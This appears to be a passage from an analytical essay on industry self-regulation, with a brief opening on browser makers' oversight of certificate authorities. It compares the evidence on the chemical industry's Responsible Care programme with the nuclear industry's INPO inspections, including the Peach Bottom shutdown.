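Browser makers can also use their power too little. The number of incidents has roughly doubled since 2017, but in 2025 Chrome's staff joined the public discussion of only 18 per cent of them, and Mozilla's staff 8 per cent. Microsoft, which trusts more root certificates than any other company, made no recorded comment on any of the 1,690 incidents, though it may have acted in private. Its root store included Fina, so Fina's unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's service put Edge users at risk.

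## Chemical and nuclear operators after their disasters

Certificate authorities obey browser makers because nobody will buy a certificate that browsers reject. No private company had similar power over chemical manufacturers or nuclear operators when an accident at one firm turned the public against its whole industry. Chemical companies responded by creating Responsible Care, a programme of management codes that for years had no outside auditors and expelled nobody. Nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends inspectors into every American nuclear power station and grades what they find. INPO has the better reputation, but there is much stronger statistical evidence about Responsible Care.

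### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies shared the bad reputation of careless ones. Nash points out that American trade associations have begun regulating their members' environmental practices only in industries the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

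The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. Every member had to take part. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American programme had six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale. They required companies to manage these areas but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. A company could comply either by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper.

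Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this lack of enforcement partly to antitrust law. The association relied on embarrassment instead, and held meetings where the chief executives of leading firms could pressure those whose firms had fallen behind.

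In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 per cent responded and that only 17 per cent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by people from other companies. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

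### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

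The comparison had three steps:

1. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. In their scheme, a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.
3. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

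Members started out dirtier than similar companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, but members improved no faster than before.

The programme may not have caused the slower improvement. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have been the keenest to join, since they had the most to gain from the badge and from other members' advice. When King and Lenox ran a second analysis that removed fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so this analysis had little data on which to base an estimate. King and Lenox concluded that the evidence that the programme failed to help its members improve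 was stronger than the evidence that it held them back. They also suggested that it might have helped indirectly, by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on a given plant's pollution.

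One influence on whether a firm joined Responsible Care was the situation at its other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the programme demands less extra work from Dow, so Dow is more likely to join. Joining also brings in its Louisiana plant, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Differences between plants that entered this way and plants that stayed out are better evidence of the programme's effect. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer its cleaner technology from one plant to the other. If it does, the method overstates the programme's benefits.

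Even so, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so membership undid between three and four years of normal progress. The size of the increase depends on the data and the method, however. An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution relative to the size of the workforce. In several versions of the calculation, it found a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution. Neither the draft nor the later paper found the average reduction that the pollution code was supposed to bring about.

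According to King and Lenox, joining an environmental programme could lead a company to pollute more because membership works like insurance. A company that can point to an industry code after an accident, or when campaigners contact it, feels less pressure to spend money on cleaning up.

Two other studies suggest that members received this kind of protection. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution, as one would expect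 from a club that admits members without checking what they do.

### A better result on accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and counted workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69 per cent.

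This estimate is less certain than its size suggests. The raw figures, in the researchers' slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show more accidents at members' plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at non-members' plants (1.12). The benefit appears only when the members' rate is compared with a statistical model's estimate of what it would have been without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members tended to run larger plants in dirtier lines of business, so they may well have faced more danger, but a fourfold difference is a lot to assume.

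The model also produces two estimates that are hard to reconcile. About two-thirds of the accidents involved chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. The estimated reduction in these accidents is 5.75 per 100 plants a year, almost twice the estimated reduction in all accidents. Both estimates can be right only if the programme increased accidents of other kinds. The most likely explanation is that the estimates are imprecise. There were only 304 accidents in 14 years, and the main result is statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

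Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be roughly 30 per cent. The smaller figure is easier to believe, and a reduction of that size would still have saved about $180 million a year.

Emissions and accidents could have moved in different directions because companies have different reasons to prevent them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own staff and raises its insurance costs. Preventing one depends largely on managers looking for faults and correcting them, which workers also want. Responsible Care could encourage this, because chief executives had to sign a yearly safety report and face their peers. Cutting emissions usually requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Some of the chemicals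 had no legal limit, so a company might gain nothing by emitting less of them.

Reducing emissions may have been like the practice in the two-firm example, which costs a firm 4 and saves it only 3. Preventing explosions may have been more like a practice that costs 4 and saves the firm 5, so a reminder is enough to get the firm to adopt it.

### What certification changed

By 2002 the codes had lost much of their purpose, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013). The association replaced the codes with a new management system and decided to require every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor. Terry Yosie of the industry association cited these changes in reply to criticism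 from Lenox, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox's research with King may have helped to bring about the changes. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme.

Members had to obtain their first certificates between 2005 and 2007 and renew them every three years. Researchers could test the effect of outside checking because the requirement applied to all members within the same few years and to no other companies. If members' emissions fell by 10 per cent after 2005 and non-members' emissions fell by 8 per cent, the researchers would attribute the difference of two percentage points to certification, because other changes in those years presumably affected both groups.

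Two studies used this method on data from 1996 to 2010:

- **Emissions.** Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect.
- **Accidents.** Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

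The 2014 draft of the accident study also found that membership itself did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010. The early benefit may have come mainly from the first companies to join, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

The result for accidents is weaker evidence than the result for emissions, because serious accidents are rare. If 400 certified plants had 1.5 accidents per 100 plants a year, they would have 36 in six years. Preventing a fifth of those would mean about seven fewer accidents, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Plants report their emissions every year, so a large improvement in emissions should have shown up.

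The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that the audits did not require companies to reach a set level of emissions. Auditors visited headquarters and plants only to confirm that a company had a management system and was following it. Potoski and Prakash did find a benefit from ISO 14001, which uses similar audits, but the plants in their study had chosen to seek certification, whereas Responsible Care required it of its members.

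### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over 100 interviews to describe how appalling the industry's safety practices had been before the accident and how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped to change them. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that another bad accident at any plant could end the public's tolerance of them all.

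INPO now has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its senior executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Utilities fund INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. Its standards go beyond what the law requires, and its inspectors look at matters that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually does not examine, such as the performance of a utility's head office.

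INPO's records on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how its inspections worked in the 1980s. A team that included staff from other utilities watched people at work and compared what it saw with written objectives, such as having supervisors monitor daily activities. Where the plant fell short, the team recorded a finding and a recommendation, and noted whether earlier teams had found the same problem. It then presented the results to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also gave the plant an overall grade, on a scale where 5 was the worst.

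The grade matters because other chief executives learn about it. Chief executives from every American nuclear station meet several times a year and must attend a meeting where they discuss INPO's evaluations of their plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face the other executives whose businesses that plant endangers. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

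The insurer also learns about the inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the utilities own, provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). In the 1980s NEIL made insuring Peach Bottom conditional on INPO sending it each evaluation report. An insurer with that information can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it, and the plant has almost no other source of property insurance. Because the utilities own NEIL, a careless operator puts the others' money at risk as well as their reputation.

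The NRC backs both with its power to order a reactor to shut down. Rees called the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its assessments from the public, but King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that it had twice chosen to reveal one to the NRC. In one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a useful test of this pressure because the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, resisted it for so long. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC:

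- **December 1984:** INPO found that performance was declining and told the chief executive.
- **December 1985:** INPO put the plant in its worst category, 5. Pate considered management so defensive about the findings that he sent the chief executive a special letter.
- **October 1986:** After some improvement, INPO raised the grade to 4.
- **31 March 1987:** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.
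- **September 1987:** INPO inspected again, found many of the same problems and lowered the grade to 5.
- **11 January 1988:** Pate wrote to the board. He blamed senior management and called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

The company's own investigation had collected reports of video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had not learned the full extent of this from its inspections, and had raised the plant's grade only five months before the shutdown. The NRC acted on reports from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after their warnings to the company's management had failed.

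INPO identified the underlying problem early and correctly. In January 1985 its inspectors said that managers did not hold people to account and that plant staff expected little support from head office. Private criticism from the industry's own experts, delivered directly to the chief executive, was not enough to change this. By the end of 1986 the NRC's chairman had also met the chief executive privately, with no more success.

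Pate used more of INPO's power in his letter of January 1988. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant and to senior officials at the NRC. He also made clear that moving the same managers into new positions would not solve the problem. Austin resigned about three weeks later, on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). That September the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine on the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

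The letter probably hastened the change of leadership, but by then the plant had earned nothing for ten months. The company needed the NRC's permission to restart it, and the NRC had already rejected the company's claim that the operators were mainly at fault. INPO's diagnosis was hard for the board to dismiss, and the need for NRC approval gave the board a reason to act on it.

### Has INPO made reactors safer?

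The recent trend is encouraging. In 2020 INPO set out to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones, within ten years. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category that needs the least INPO attention, and the aim is to reach 90 per cent by 2030. These are INPO's own measures, and Place did not say how many events there had been.

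No American reactor has had a severe accident since Three Mile Island, but this longer record is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50, according to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO. If that estimate was right and the risk never fell, the chance of reaching 2026 without such an accident would still have been about 24 per cent.

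Even if the risk did fall, it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members, as they could for Responsible Care, which many chemical companies had not joined. The NRC's stricter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' decades of added experience could also have reduced the risk. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies, and they make it plausible that the pressure improved safety. But they cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which made the pressure credible.

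INPO and the NRC also depend on each other in ways that make their effects hard to separate statistically. For example, INPO accredits the training programmes that federal rules require, and the NRC reviews the process every year. A five-person panel decides whether to renew each accreditation, and three of its members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

### Secrecy and candour

The public cannot see INPO's grades. People who lived near Peach Bottom could not have known in early 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in their worst category, more than a year before it closed.

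POGO's broader complaint is that the NRC left too much of its job to the industry. It quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". The NRC and INPO are still close. INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, in which the American government explains its nuclear safety record to other countries. If a regulator relies on private inspections whose results nobody else can read, outsiders have trouble judging either the plants or the regulator.

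INPO's defenders reply that confidentiality makes people candid, and Pate's letters to Philadelphia Electric were certainly blunt. A shift supervisor will say as little as possible if he expects to see his words in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and an inspector may soften a criticism that could move a utility's share price.

Peach Bottom also shows the limits of this argument. Confidentiality let INPO speak frankly to the company, but its managers were still defensive in private, and the chief operating officer at first resisted letting INPO read the records of the internal investigation. Confidentiality also removed public pressure, which might have worked sooner than three years of private meetings.

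The secrecy of the private inspector's reports is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes much of what it finds. Its June 1986 report on Peach Bottom, for example, criticised management for a lack of involvement.

### What separates the two programmes

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | The trade association | INPO, under a board of utility executives |
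| **Who must follow them** | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies in the 1990s | Every company that runs an American nuclear power station |
| **How far members compete** | Directly, for the same customers | Little, at least when INPO began |
| **Who checks** | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | INPO's staff and experts from other plants |
| **What happens to a firm that falls short** | Expulsion in theory, but never by 2000 | A poor grade in front of other chief executives, and a report to the insurer |
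| **State backing** | Agencies that enforce the law but not the codes | A regulator that can close the plant |
| **Evidence that harm fell** | None for pollution, some for accidents before 2002 | Improving indicators, but no comparison group |

With only two programmes and so many differences between them, nobody can say for certain which difference mattered most. One clue is that studies of certification found no measurable improvement in emissions or accidents when Responsible Care added outside auditors but left most of the other differences in place. INPO's inspectors do more than those auditors, since they watch operators at work and grade the results, but the people who receive their findings also have more power to act on them.

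King and Lenox conclude that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from going easy on it. INPO is well informed but not really an outsider, because the utilities run it. It makes up for this by passing information to an insurer and a regulator that can act on it. The chemical association had no similar partner for its codes. A plant could ignore the pollution code without breaking the law, and the government then had no reason to step in.

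Competition probably mattered as well. When INPO began, most American utilities were the only suppliers of electricity in their areas, so they could tell each other about a faulty valve without losing customers. Regulators also usually let them recover the cost of repairs through their prices. A chemical company that spends more on pollution control than its rivals, however, may have to charge more for the same product.

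The nuclear commentator Devanney describes INPO as a bureaucratic monopoly that large utilities control, and thinks those utilities are unlikely to welcome new competitors. He says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, a cost that would be harder for a small newcomer to afford.

The arrival of companies with new reactor designs will test whether INPO's methods work among firms that compete more directly. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first of these companies to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Place told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was preparing the non-disclosure agreements it needed to talk to some of them. INPO has had little contact with a further group of developers, many of which are working on very small reactors,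 although an accident at one of their reactors could still damage the whole industry.
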